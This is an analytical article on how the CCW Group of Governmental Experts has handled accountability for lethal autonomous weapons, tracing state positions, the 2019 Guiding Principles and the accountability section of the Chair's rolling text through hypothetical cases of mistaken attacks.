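# Accountability for autonomous weapons in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts

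## The CCW talks, the law of responsibility and the 2019 Guiding Principles

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981, is a treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Since 2014 its parties have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The parties have repeatedly discussed who is accountable when such a weapon causes unlawful harm. They gave their first joint answer in 2019, when they endorsed eleven non-binding Guiding Principles, including two on accountability that refer to existing law.

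### The convention and its expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and rules on particular weapons in protocols that states join separately. The five protocols cover non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The treaty has 128 parties, formally called High Contracting Parties, which normally meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have usually thought of these rules as a sixth protocol.

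In 2013 the parties asked the chair of their annual meeting to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's online overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The discussions did not commit any government; the chairs submitted their reports "under their own responsibility" (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). At that conference, in December 2016, the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Their decision, reprinted in United Nations (2017), gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The group met only once that year, for five days in November.

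Although its name suggests a small panel of independent specialists, the GGE is open to every CCW party, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. They add that the parties deliberately kept the mandate broad because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed widely about what the problem was. The move to a formal group meant that governments could adopt a joint report with conclusions and recommendations, instead of the chair issuing a personal summary, and send it to the annual meeting for a decision.

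They can do so only by consensus. The mandate for 2018 told the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", and the mandate for 2024 to 2026, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, uses the same wording. In practice, the chair presents a text, and it passes if no party objects. There is no vote, so one state can block a text that all the others support. It can even block a protocol that it never intends to join, although a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The rule has most of its effect during drafting, when chairs remove whatever a determined delegation has said it will refuse.

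At the August 2018 session, many states called for a treaty or a political declaration. The meeting ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning, but the group, which decides by consensus, kept its existing mandate, according to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022) describes Russia alone overriding the priorities of nearly everyone else at that November's annual meeting of all the parties, with "consensus" working as a veto. Two years later, Russian objections to the role of observers made the whole annual meeting informal, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Acheson and Varella both write for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns on the issue, and their tone is partisan, but the procedure does work as they describe it. The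 argument for keeping consensus is that a rule on weapons achieves little without the states that build them.

### Three routes of responsibility in existing law

International law already has three ways to hold someone responsible for unlawful harm in war, none of which mentions or excludes autonomous weapons.

The first is state responsibility. Under the articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, a claimant must show that conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually straightforward in war, because armed forces are an organ of the state and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of their members. The claimant need not identify the individual at fault, or prove intent unless the particular rule requires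 it. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation, through restitution, compensation or a formal acknowledgement of the wrong. Enforcement is harder, since one state can take another before the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the GGE confirmed by consensus that a state's responsibility for wrongful acts extends to those involving LAWS.

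Under individual criminal responsibility, a person can be imprisoned for a war crime. A prosecutor must prove that the accused committed, ordered or assisted the crime with the necessary state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, that normally means intent and knowledge. The crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires intentionally directing an attack against them. For a disproportionate attack, the accused must have launched it knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases, but ordinary carelessness has not been enough. National courts and courts-martial try most such cases.

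Command responsibility can make superiors criminally liable even if they gave no criminal order. The prosecutor must prove that forces under the superior's effective control committed crimes, that the superior knew or should have known of them, and that the superior failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. Because "should have known" is a lower bar than knowledge, a commander who avoided learning of the crimes can still be liable. But command responsibility requires a crime by a human subordinate. A weapon has no state of mind and cannot commit a crime, so a commander cannot be liable in this way for what the weapon alone did.

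### The alleged accountability gap

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that searches a stretch of road for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds. The weapon has passed its legal review and its tests, and reconnaissance shows no civilians in the area. A fault that nobody could have foreseen causes the weapon to mistake two buses for armoured vehicles, and the passengers die.

The commander did not intend to hit civilians and did not know that it would happen, so a prosecution for a war crime fails. A prosecution based on command responsibility also fails, because no subordinate committed a crime and the commander had no warning of one. The launch is plainly attributable to the state, but a claim against the state also requires a breach. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), submitted to the GGE, the United States proposed the conclusions that international humanitarian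 law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, judges a decision on the information available at the time, and that unintended harm from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". If both are right, the state may choose to pay the families but owes them nothing under the law of state responsibility.

This is the accountability gap, the alleged situation in which an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held to account. Part of the dispute is over what counts as "unlawful". Someone who accepts the American reasoning can regard the bus passengers' deaths as a tragic accident that broke no law, as when a conventional missile loses its guidance. But if killing them broke the rule against attacking civilians, whatever the commander believed, then the state is liable and there is still no individual to prosecute.

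Small changes in the facts would close the gap. If a test report had recorded the confusion between buses and armour, the official who fielded the weapon anyway would have had knowledge. So would a commander who watched the first bus burn and left the weapon running. The example therefore covers only failures that nobody foresaw and nobody could interrupt. Autonomy differs from a broken guidance fin because the weapon selects its target after the last human decision, in circumstances that the person who made that decision may never have pictured. More of the possible failures then fall outside anyone's intent or knowledge, and designers, testers, trainers and commanders may each have contributed only a small part.

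Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that seeks public scrutiny of weapons, doubted in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that an accountability gap was inevitable. He argued that accountability depends on the human structures around a weapon, so a gap would be a failure of those structures and not of the technology. He thought it better to worry about nearly the opposite case, in which a commander remains formally accountable under the chain of command but is not reasonably responsible for the outcome, because the institution authorised a system with too much freedom of action. He also warned that, over time, armed forces might spread both responsibility and accountability so thinly that neither fell on anyone. This is a more serious objection than the gap alone, because it would apply even if every army could name an officer in charge of every weapon.

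### The eleven Guiding Principles

Ten of the eleven principles date from 2018. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists them under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles" and records that the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on "human-machine interaction". That wording is more neutral than a reference to human control, which the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed, according to Reaching Critical Will. The new principle became (c), so the accountability principle, which was (c) in 2018, is now (d).

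The parties endorsed the guiding principles at their annual meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. The decision is in paragraph 31 of the meeting's final report, CCW/MSP/2019/9, published in Spanish as the United Nations' *Informe final* (2019), and the principles are in Annex III. The Arms Control Association reported that the parties could not agree at the same meeting to begin work on a legal instrument.

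In the first principle, (a), the parties affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS. Principles (b) and (d) deal with responsibility and accountability, while (c) covers human-machine interaction as a means of complying with the law. Under (e), states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Principles (f) and (g) cover security, proliferation and risk assessment. The last four are more political. States should consider how the technology might help uphold the law (h), should not describe machines as if they were people (i), should not hamper peaceful uses (j), and should regard the CCW as an appropriate forum (k).

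The guiding principles are not legally binding. The parties did not adopt them as a protocol, no state ratified them, and their introduction presents them as a guide for the group's continued work. In their November 2019 decision, the parties also left the group free to develop them further. The NGO Article 36 concluded from this that the principles are not an end in themselves. France and Germany, through a coalition called the Alliance for Multilateralism, attached the eleven principles to a political declaration without changing the text. Where a principle restates existing law, that law binds states to the same extent as before. For principle (e), the extent varies by state, because the duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, and American officials do not regard that duty as customary law.

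The principles still influence negotiations because every party accepted them and a delegation that wants to retreat from one has to explain why. Their wording on accountability reappeared from 2024 in the rolling text, the Chair's draft for a possible instrument.

### A close reading of principles (b) and (d)

In Principle (b), the parties state that human "responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. The advocacy group Article 36 thought the reason obvious but worth stating, since even some opponents of autonomous weapons had mistakenly written as if the machine, rather than people, had to obey the law of proportionality.

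Principle (b) refers to responsibility for "decisions". In the example of the buses, the commander decided to launch and remains responsible for the launch, but nobody decided to attack buses. A state could therefore comply fully with principle (b) and still have no one to answer for the deaths. The parties also did not specify which human they meant. The reference to the life cycle brings in many candidates. In 2018 the group had worked through a list of stages that ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards, but it did not divide responsibility among the people at those stages. It noted in its report that year that states should go on "clarifying the accountability threads throughout these phases", in effect admitting that the work was unfinished.

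Principle (d) is wider, covering "developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system in the framework of the CCW". Accountability for all of these "must be ensured in accordance with applicable international law", including by operating the systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principle does not specify who must ensure it. A year before the ten principles, according to Digital Watch, the GGE had concluded that states must ensure accountability for lethal action by the weapons their forces use. The 2018 wording omits states, though one can still infer that the duty is theirs, since only states run armies and courts-martial.

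The reference to applicable law does not settle which of the three routes applies. One government could satisfy it by accepting state responsibility and paying compensation, while another could insist that it also calls for prosecutions. If existing law makes nobody liable for the buses, a promise of accountability in accordance with that law changes nothing for the passengers' families. The phrase about a responsible chain of command describes how armed forces should organise themselves before anything goes wrong, with identifiable people giving the orders. Despite the similar wording, this differs from command responsibility, which is a ground for convicting a superior afterwards. The word "including" also makes the chain of command only one means of ensuring accountability, but the parties named no others.

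Neither principle covers what should happen after an incident. They contain no duty to investigate, to keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct how the weapon chose its target, to report findings, or to compensate victims. In 2020 the United States suggested that the group set out good practices in this area, including procedures for reporting possible violations, investigations, and disciplinary measures where appropriate. States disagreed over whether such practices, within an ordinary chain of command, were enough or whether accountability needed its own binding rules.

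## Chain of command or binding rules: state positions from 2018 to 2023

Governments took sides on new law before they agreed on any principles. At the April 2018 session, Austria and three other states called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons for the first time. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force*. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument", as quoted by Reaching Critical Will. The instrument would ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, listed the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group and Mexico among those who wanted a negotiating mandate, and reported that the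 United States and Russia had said they would reject one. Under the consensus rule, either state could block the mandate by itself.

Both groups of states accepted that a machine cannot be held accountable, but they disagreed about whether existing law is enough to hold people responsible when a weapon chooses its own target.

### The American and British argument

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) states that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. In this view, the weapon is a tool, and its software does not have to make legal assessments. People make the legal judgement when they set limits on the weapon's use. An earlier US paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*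 (2018), gives two examples of such limits. A commander could confine the weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, or use one whose sensors respond only to the emissions of military radar.

Armed forces carry out these duties through what the American papers call responsible commands, and no one person has to fulfil every duty. A commander with authority over the necessary resources might decide whether a precaution is feasible, while a subordinate unit delivers a warning. Everyone who takes part in an attack must still show due regard for civilians. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States extended responsibility to designers, developers and the officials who authorise acquisition or deployment, each for their own decisions under IHL. It added that using a machine is not a legal excuse. This partly answers the concern that responsibility disappears when many people contribute,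 because someone made each decision. It is a weaker answer when every decision was reasonable but together they killed civilians.

The United States also dealt with weapons that attack targets the commander did not know about when activating the weapon, and compared them with weapons already in use. An active protection system fires automatically at incoming rockets that nobody has yet seen, and an anti-tank mine is laid for a tank that may never come. In the US view, a commander using such a weapon can respect the principle of distinction by intending to hit only military objectives, provided the weapon selects them reliably enough. The commander must also judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive and take feasible precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or fitting a self-destruct mechanism. The chair's summary of that year's session, GGE on LAWS (2019), includes the opposing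 view that human judgement must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful. Mines are also an awkward precedent for relying on general law, because a separate CCW protocol restricts them.

A commander's legal fault depends on a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. In its 2019 paper, the United States considered it reasonable to rely on a machine's assessment of a target in combat if the machine rarely mistook civilian objects for military ones and other intelligence supported the result. Reliance would be unreasonable if the error rate was significant, other information contradicted the machine and there was no need to hurry. A commander can therefore break the law by relying too readily on a weapon that misidentifies a target.

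Testing, training and legal review must produce the information commanders rely on. In the 2020 commentaries, American officials also treated military doctrine as a standard that a state can use to hold its own personnel accountable under domestic law. If a commander took a weapon tested only against radar sites and, contrary to orders, sent it to hunt vehicles in a town, a court-martial could punish the disobedience without proof that the commander meant to kill civilians. This is the most convincing part of the American case, because military discipline can punish carelessness that the law of war crimes usually does not cover. The 2019 paper also suggested that a weapon's logs could help investigators by automatically recording how it had operated.

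The United States rejected "human control" as the test. It argued in its 2018 paper that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends may have full control over the weapon while exercising hardly any judgement. It also argued that less human involvement can be better, since defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. American policy therefore required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the situation. In the same paper, the United States opposed new international standards because it said technical progress might soon make them obsolete.

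Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a British working paper from August 2018, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, whose subtitle refers to "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". The paper added national policy to the chair's list of phases in which people could exercise control, according to Reaching Critical Will. This approach lets governments look for human control in decisions made long before an attack. At the 2023 session, the British delegation said in *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)* that the full application of IHL was a point of consensus in almost all the proposals before the group. In another statement, the United Kingdom recommended developing "norms of practice" that meet the requirements of IHL, to avoid redundancy.

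### The case for binding rules

For Austria, Brazil and their allies, people can answer only for effects that they were able to control, so the law has to secure control before it can promise accountability. Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) contains three conditions for anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous weapon:

- They must understand what will trigger the weapon, including what would trigger an unintended attack, and be able to trace the outcome back to human agency.
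- They must assess the context in which it will operate.
- They must limit the duration, area and number of its attacks as far as necessary to make an informed legal judgement, and be able to adjust, interrupt or deactivate it if it would otherwise operate outside the context they assessed.

Austria would prohibit any weapon that could not meet all three conditions.

American officials recommended many of the same measures, but they treated monitoring or a self-destruct mechanism as a precaution that a commander takes where feasible. Austria would make the ability to intervene a condition of using the weapon at all. Its demand for understanding may be too strict if taken literally, because someone would have to know in advance every circumstance that could cause a mistaken attack, and no amount of testing can provide that knowledge. If Austria meant a good general understanding, the condition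 is close to existing American training requirements, and an unforeseen fault like the one that destroyed the two buses could still leave nobody to blame.

Austria (2025) explained the problem of intent more fully outside the GGE, at United Nations consultations in New York in May 2025. It argued that limits to human control could make it hard to establish individual accountability, because the people involved may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal law requires. It also warned that some actors might use autonomous weapons deliberately to diffuse accountability. The United States had taken the position in 2020 that accidental harm is not in itself a violation. On that view, if the deaths broke no law, acquitting the commander is correct and there is no accountability gap to close. This is a reply to the concern about intent, but it is weaker when a government chooses an opaque weapon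 because nobody will be able to prove what its commanders knew.

In the 2021 talks, Brazil, Chile and Mexico called for bans on autonomous weapons that lacked human control or did not allow responsibility to be attributed, the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. Under such a rule, a state would have to establish who would answer for a weapon's actions before fielding it. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), cites a joint paper by the three governments from June 2021. An informal group of ten other states, including Argentina and the Philippines, wanted a new protocol to ban weapons without sufficient predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability.

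American officials acknowledged in a 2018 paper that AI systems whose processes are opaque to operators create "trust and accountability issues". They proposed to solve this through engineering, and pointed to a military research project on AI that can explain its reasoning. The treaty supporters considered such opacity a ground for prohibition.

The treaty supporters also objected that general rules and voluntary principles leave each government to decide how much control is enough. In New York, Austria noted that states in the GGE had significantly different notions of control and predictability, and that the effectiveness of a legal review depends on how specific the rules it applies are. The American papers partly support this objection. Under the 2019 paper, the test of due regard depends on "the general practice of States and common standards of the military profession". If many armed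 forces adopted lax practices, they could lower the standard by which others judge them.

Austria also answered the American objections. Its 2023 paper favours "technology-neutral and functional" rules, which would regulate what people must understand and be able to do, whatever the technology. Such rules should become outdated more slowly than technical specifications. Austria agreed that an operator who merely approves a machine's proposals is not enough, and wanted rules that states could not evade through nominal human input. On whether IHL is sufficient, it pointed out that many disarmament treaties apply general rules to a particular kind of weapon, as does the CCW itself.

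### The draft articles and draft Protocol VI

By 2023 both camps had submitted texts written as articles, like a treaty. In March, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland joined as a sponsor of a later revision, which UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists among the session's papers. Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted the rival proposal, Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), and fourteen states submitted a new draft in 2023. Neither Austria nor Brazil sponsored either version, although a Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Soares Damico, chaired the GGE in both years.

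| | Draft articles, March 2023 | Draft Protocol VI, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Create no legal obligation | Would bind the states that joined |
| Who bears the duties | States; some rules also apply to commanders, planners and operators | States |
| People to hold accountable | The state's own personnel, through domestic law and a responsible chain of command | The whole chain of command, and those involved in manufacture and development |
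| Records | No specific duty to log a weapon's operation | States must regulate the registration, tracking and analysis of weapons |
| Investigation | States should have internal reporting and investigate or review possible violations of IHL | No express duty to investigate; states must prevent and suppress violations of the protocol |
| Redress for victims | No provision | No provision |
| Outside scrutiny | No provision | Annual conference and annual compliance reports |

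The non-binding draft is more detailed on investigation. Under its Article 6, a state should deploy autonomous weapons only if it has ways to report incidents, review them and take appropriate action, including against its personnel. The treaty supporters omitted these steps. They proposed a general duty to suppress violations and left each government to work out the procedure, but they would have required the records that an investigation needs. The United States had praised system logs in 2019, but the non-binding draft it co-sponsored does not ask states to keep them.

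After an attack like the one on the two buses, a state following the draft articles would review the incident and could discipline anyone who had ignored training or orders. If everyone had followed them, the review could properly end without finding anyone at fault. Draft Protocol VI would also require the state to show that it had retained meaningful human control, which the draft defines to include operators' ability to supervise the weapon and abort its operation. If they could not, the state would be in breach whether or not anyone had foreseen the fault. The ordinary law of state responsibility would then require reparation, although the draft does not mention reparation. There might still be no individual to prosecute. If the operators could have aborted the attack but had no reason to suspect a fault, the protocol might not help the families either.

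Each text also has a ban that is narrower than it first appears. Article 1 of the draft articles rules out designing weapons to carry out attacks "that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". This resembles the ban that Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted, but on the American view a commander is always responsible for the decision to use a weapon, so it is hard to identify any weapon the clause would exclude, apart from one designed to attack without anyone's authority. The main prohibition in draft Protocol VI applies to weapons that are designed to attack outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, it does not cover a weapon that meets only one of those conditions, though the separate duty to retain human control would still apply.

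Under the binding protocol drafted in 2022, states would still have judged themselves. Each government would have reviewed its own weapons, regulated its own register and written its own compliance report. Other parties could have questioned those reports at the annual conference, but the draft created no inspectors or tribunal.

### What the parties agreed from 2021 to 2023

The GGE held three sessions in 2021 and failed to agree on a substantive report for that December's Sixth Review Conference. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, attributed much of the failure to Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, issued the draft as a summary under his own responsibility. The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December and did not open treaty negotiations. The Japan Times reported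 that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. The two accounts describe different stages, and together they show resistance from governments that otherwise had little in common.

The conference renewed the GGE's mandate for 2022, asking it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the CCW's existing protocols as one example. States could therefore discuss a draft protocol but had no mandate to negotiate one. In its 2022 report, the group listed the options delegations had presented, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures.

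The group agreed on a short paragraph about responsibility that year. Its sentence on state responsibility closely follows one the United States adapted from the International Law Commission's articles and proposed in 2020. The paragraph omits the American proposal that accidental harm is not in itself a violation. The parties therefore left open whether a malfunction that kills civilians is a wrongful act for which the state is responsible.

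In the same paragraph, the United Nations report states that "Humans responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks must comply with" IHL. This covers commanders, planners and operators, but does not expressly mention the designers and acquisition officials whom the United States had included in its own list. The group did not say who should investigate people who breach this duty or what should happen to them.

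In 2023 the parties agreed on more operational detail but less on responsibility. In its *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), the GGE on LAWS concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It added that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of a weapon's operation, and should train its operators. The draft articles contain all of these measures, while Austria's paper has only the limits on duration and area. The new conclusions have no clause on state responsibility, individual liability or investigations. The group only stressed the importance of its earlier conclusions and recalled that the parties had endorsed the Guiding Principles.

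The group described control in wording that both camps could accept. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an observer in the GGE, quotes the English text, in which control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The group did not specify that this control must be human, and it linked control to compliance without mentioning accountability. After the May session, the ICRC (2023) described the outcome as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could be the basis for new international rules, but said that more specific and practical regulations would be needed. The group left the decision on how to continue the work to that November's meeting of the parties.

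## The accountability section of the rolling text, 2024 to June 2026

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", whereas the mandate for 2022 had asked only for "possible measures". The new mandate left open whether the instrument would be a protocol, a political declaration or something weaker, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft its possible contents without agreeing to one. It also meant that delegates had to argue over "must" and "should" without knowing whether either word would bind them. The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told them in March 2026 that the task was "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

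In den Bosch put forward the first rolling text at the group's second session in 2024. He later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work, in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft articles and draft Protocol VI had each come from one camp, but the rolling text was the Chair's, so a delegation could accept a sentence in it without endorsing a rival's proposal. The sponsors of the non-binding draft articles continued to put forward their own text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes a version submitted that year by eleven states, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the three Baltic countries.

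The rolling text has five sections, which delegates call boxes. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025), a briefing by the Chair, lists their subjects as a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability (Box V).

The Chair issued dated versions on 26 November 2024, 12 May 2025, 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. He also rewrote parts of the text during sessions, but in March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026 those rewrites covered only Boxes I to III. Delegations evidently found Box V less contentious than the definition of LAWS or the wording on human control, though they may also have paid it less attention because it came last.

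In the December 2025 version, the Chair merged paragraph 2 of Box V with the former paragraphs 3 and 4 to remove redundancies (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026). He also moved the requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from Box II, which covers existing IHL, to Box III, which covers obligations specific to LAWS. Australia had asked in March 2025 for the phrase to be removed from Box II because it was not an existing IHL norm (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2025). The move matters for accountability because Austria and its allies argue that people can be held responsible only for what they control.

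### The five paragraphs of Box V

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its accountability section has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Verb | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "remain"; "should" for the life cycle | Responsibility of states, parties to armed conflict and individuals for their decisions about LAWS |
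| 2 | "must" | Individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control |
| 3 | "should" | Understandable interfaces, guidance and instructions, and training |
| 4 | "must" | Steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law |
| 5 | "must" | Internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents and take appropriate action |

If the elements became a protocol, each "must" would become a legal duty for the states that joined, rather than the promise it would be in a political declaration. Some of these duties already bind states. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, for example, require every state to search for and prosecute people accused of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons, and to suppress other violations.

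Paragraph 1 develops Guiding Principle (b), in which the parties said that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons must be retained. The new wording replaces "human" with states, parties to armed conflict, and individuals. A party to a conflict can be a rebel group, so the paragraph covers armed groups as well as governments, although the other four paragraphs put duties on states alone. It also extends responsibility from decisions on use to decisions "with regard to LAWS", which would include a decision to buy a system or approve its design. But "must be retained" has become "remain at all times", qualified by "in accordance with applicable international law", so the first sentence describes existing law. This suits governments that think existing law is sufficient, but it does not make anyone liable who was not already.

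Under Guiding Principle (d), accountability "must be ensured", but the parties did not specify by whom. Paragraph 2 assigns this duty to states and makes the accountability "individual". Paying compensation would therefore no longer be enough, because a state would also have to hold the people involved accountable.

Paragraph 2 is narrower than the principle in other ways. The principle covered developing, deploying and using a weapon under applicable international law, whereas paragraph 2 covers only "means or methods of warfare involving the use of LAWS" and refers to states' obligations under IHL. An official who approved a defective design would remain responsible under paragraph 1, but the state would have no clear duty under paragraph 2 to hold that official to account. The text also does not define "individual accountability", which could mean a prosecution, a demotion or a reprimand.

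The sections also differ on whether a chain of command is mandatory. Box III lists operating LAWS under a "responsible chain of command and control" among the measures that states *should* take to ensure human judgement and control. Under Box V, states *must* do this as part of ensuring accountability, and Box V also specifies "human" command. A government that wanted to treat the chain of command as optional could cite Box III, but its critics could point to Box V.

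Paragraph 3 is the only recommendation among the duties on states. Under it, states "should" provide interfaces that people can understand, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in both that guidance and the system's capabilities and limitations. The stated aims are to promote human responsibility and accountability and to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. "Should" is too weak for measures on which much else depends, since a commander who never learned what a weapon cannot do has a good defence when it does the wrong thing. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines is stricter, as its parties must require their armed forces to issue instructions and to train personnel according to their duties.

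Paragraph 4 also resembles the mine protocol. It requires states to take "all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The mine protocol has almost the same wording but adds territory under a state's control, which makes it easier to apply to land that an army occupies abroad. The measures it requires include criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The rolling text has no such clause, even though the GGE's mandate required the group to take the existing protocols into account.

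Paragraph 5 requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that "may involve violations of IHL". The threshold is low, since a state would have to investigate a possible violation without waiting for proof. The draft articles that the United States and its co-sponsors proposed in 2023 recommended similar procedures with the word "should", so the rolling text goes furthest beyond that non-binding proposal in its duty to investigate.

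The duty would still leave each government to investigate itself. When delegations returned to the wording in September 2026, Peru said it could accept deleting "internal", according to the United Nations transcript. Mozambique supported internal mechanisms and wanted each state to decide how to set them up. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations were already customary law and did not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. If Ukraine is right, every government would still have the duty if paragraph 5 were deleted, but there would no longer be an agreed statement of it in the text.

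### A hypothetical attack on an ambulance

Suppose that a brigade sends an autonomous system to search ten kilometres of supply road for two hours and attack armoured vehicles. It hits a military ambulance built on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier and kills the driver and two wounded soldiers. The ambulance is marked with a red cross, but the system recognises vehicles by shape and heat and cannot detect the emblem. The army's test report mentions this limitation. The officer who wrote the training course had read the report but left the limitation out of the course, so the commander does not know about it.

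Under paragraph 1, the state remains responsible for fielding the system and the commander for launching it. The training officer is also responsible for the content of the course, if setting it counts as a decision with regard to LAWS. None of this establishes that the attack was unlawful. IHL protects ambulances, but the state could use the American argument about accidental harm. However, the system worked as designed, and the army had the relevant fact on file. A claim that the state failed to take feasible precautions would therefore be much stronger than if nobody had foreseen the failure.

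Paragraph 2 requires the state to ensure individual accountability, and the chain of command makes it easy to identify who ordered the mission. The commander did not intend to attack an ambulance or know that it would happen, so a prosecution for a war crime would probably fail. The training officer is more at fault but did not intend the attack either, and knowing that a system cannot detect an emblem is not the same as knowing that it will strike a particular ambulance. The state could discipline the training officer under military law and argue that this satisfied paragraph 2. Another government might reply that three deaths warrant a criminal trial, and the text would not settle the argument.

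The training failure falls under paragraph 3. The course should have covered the limitation, and the interface should have made clear to the operator that the category "armoured vehicle" included ambulances. Because these are recommendations to the state, a state that omits them does not breach Box V, and the text imposes no personal duty on the training officer.

A state might have more difficulty under Box III, which prohibits using LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The families could argue that the commander could not have anticipated this effect, and the army could answer that its engineers had. Box III does specify that those responsible for a system's use should be able to anticipate its effects, but the wording is again only "should".

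After the attack, paragraph 4 would require the state to prevent a repetition. Appropriate steps might include withdrawing the system from roads that ambulances use, correcting the course and warning other units. A commander who launched the same mission a month later, after such a warning, could no longer plead ignorance, and a prosecutor would have far better evidence that the commander knew of the danger.

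Paragraph 5 would require an investigation, because an attack on an ambulance may involve a violation. A competent investigator would compare the test report with the course material and find the omission within days. But the investigator could belong to the same army and even the same command. The state would have no duty to publish the findings, send them to the families, or keep the system's logs. Acheson reported that some observers complained in January 2026 that the December version lacked previously agreed language on traceability. Traceability here means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Without logs, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the software mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier or the operator set the wrong target type.

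Box V contains no provision on reparation. The ambulance crew's state could still claim reparation under the general law of state responsibility if the attack breached international law. At the 2025 session Mexico suggested a clause saying that the elements did not affect obligations under other bodies of law, including human rights law and the law of international responsibility. The December text has no such clause. The general law would still apply, but an express reference to it would have made it harder to treat Box V as a complete list of what a state owes.

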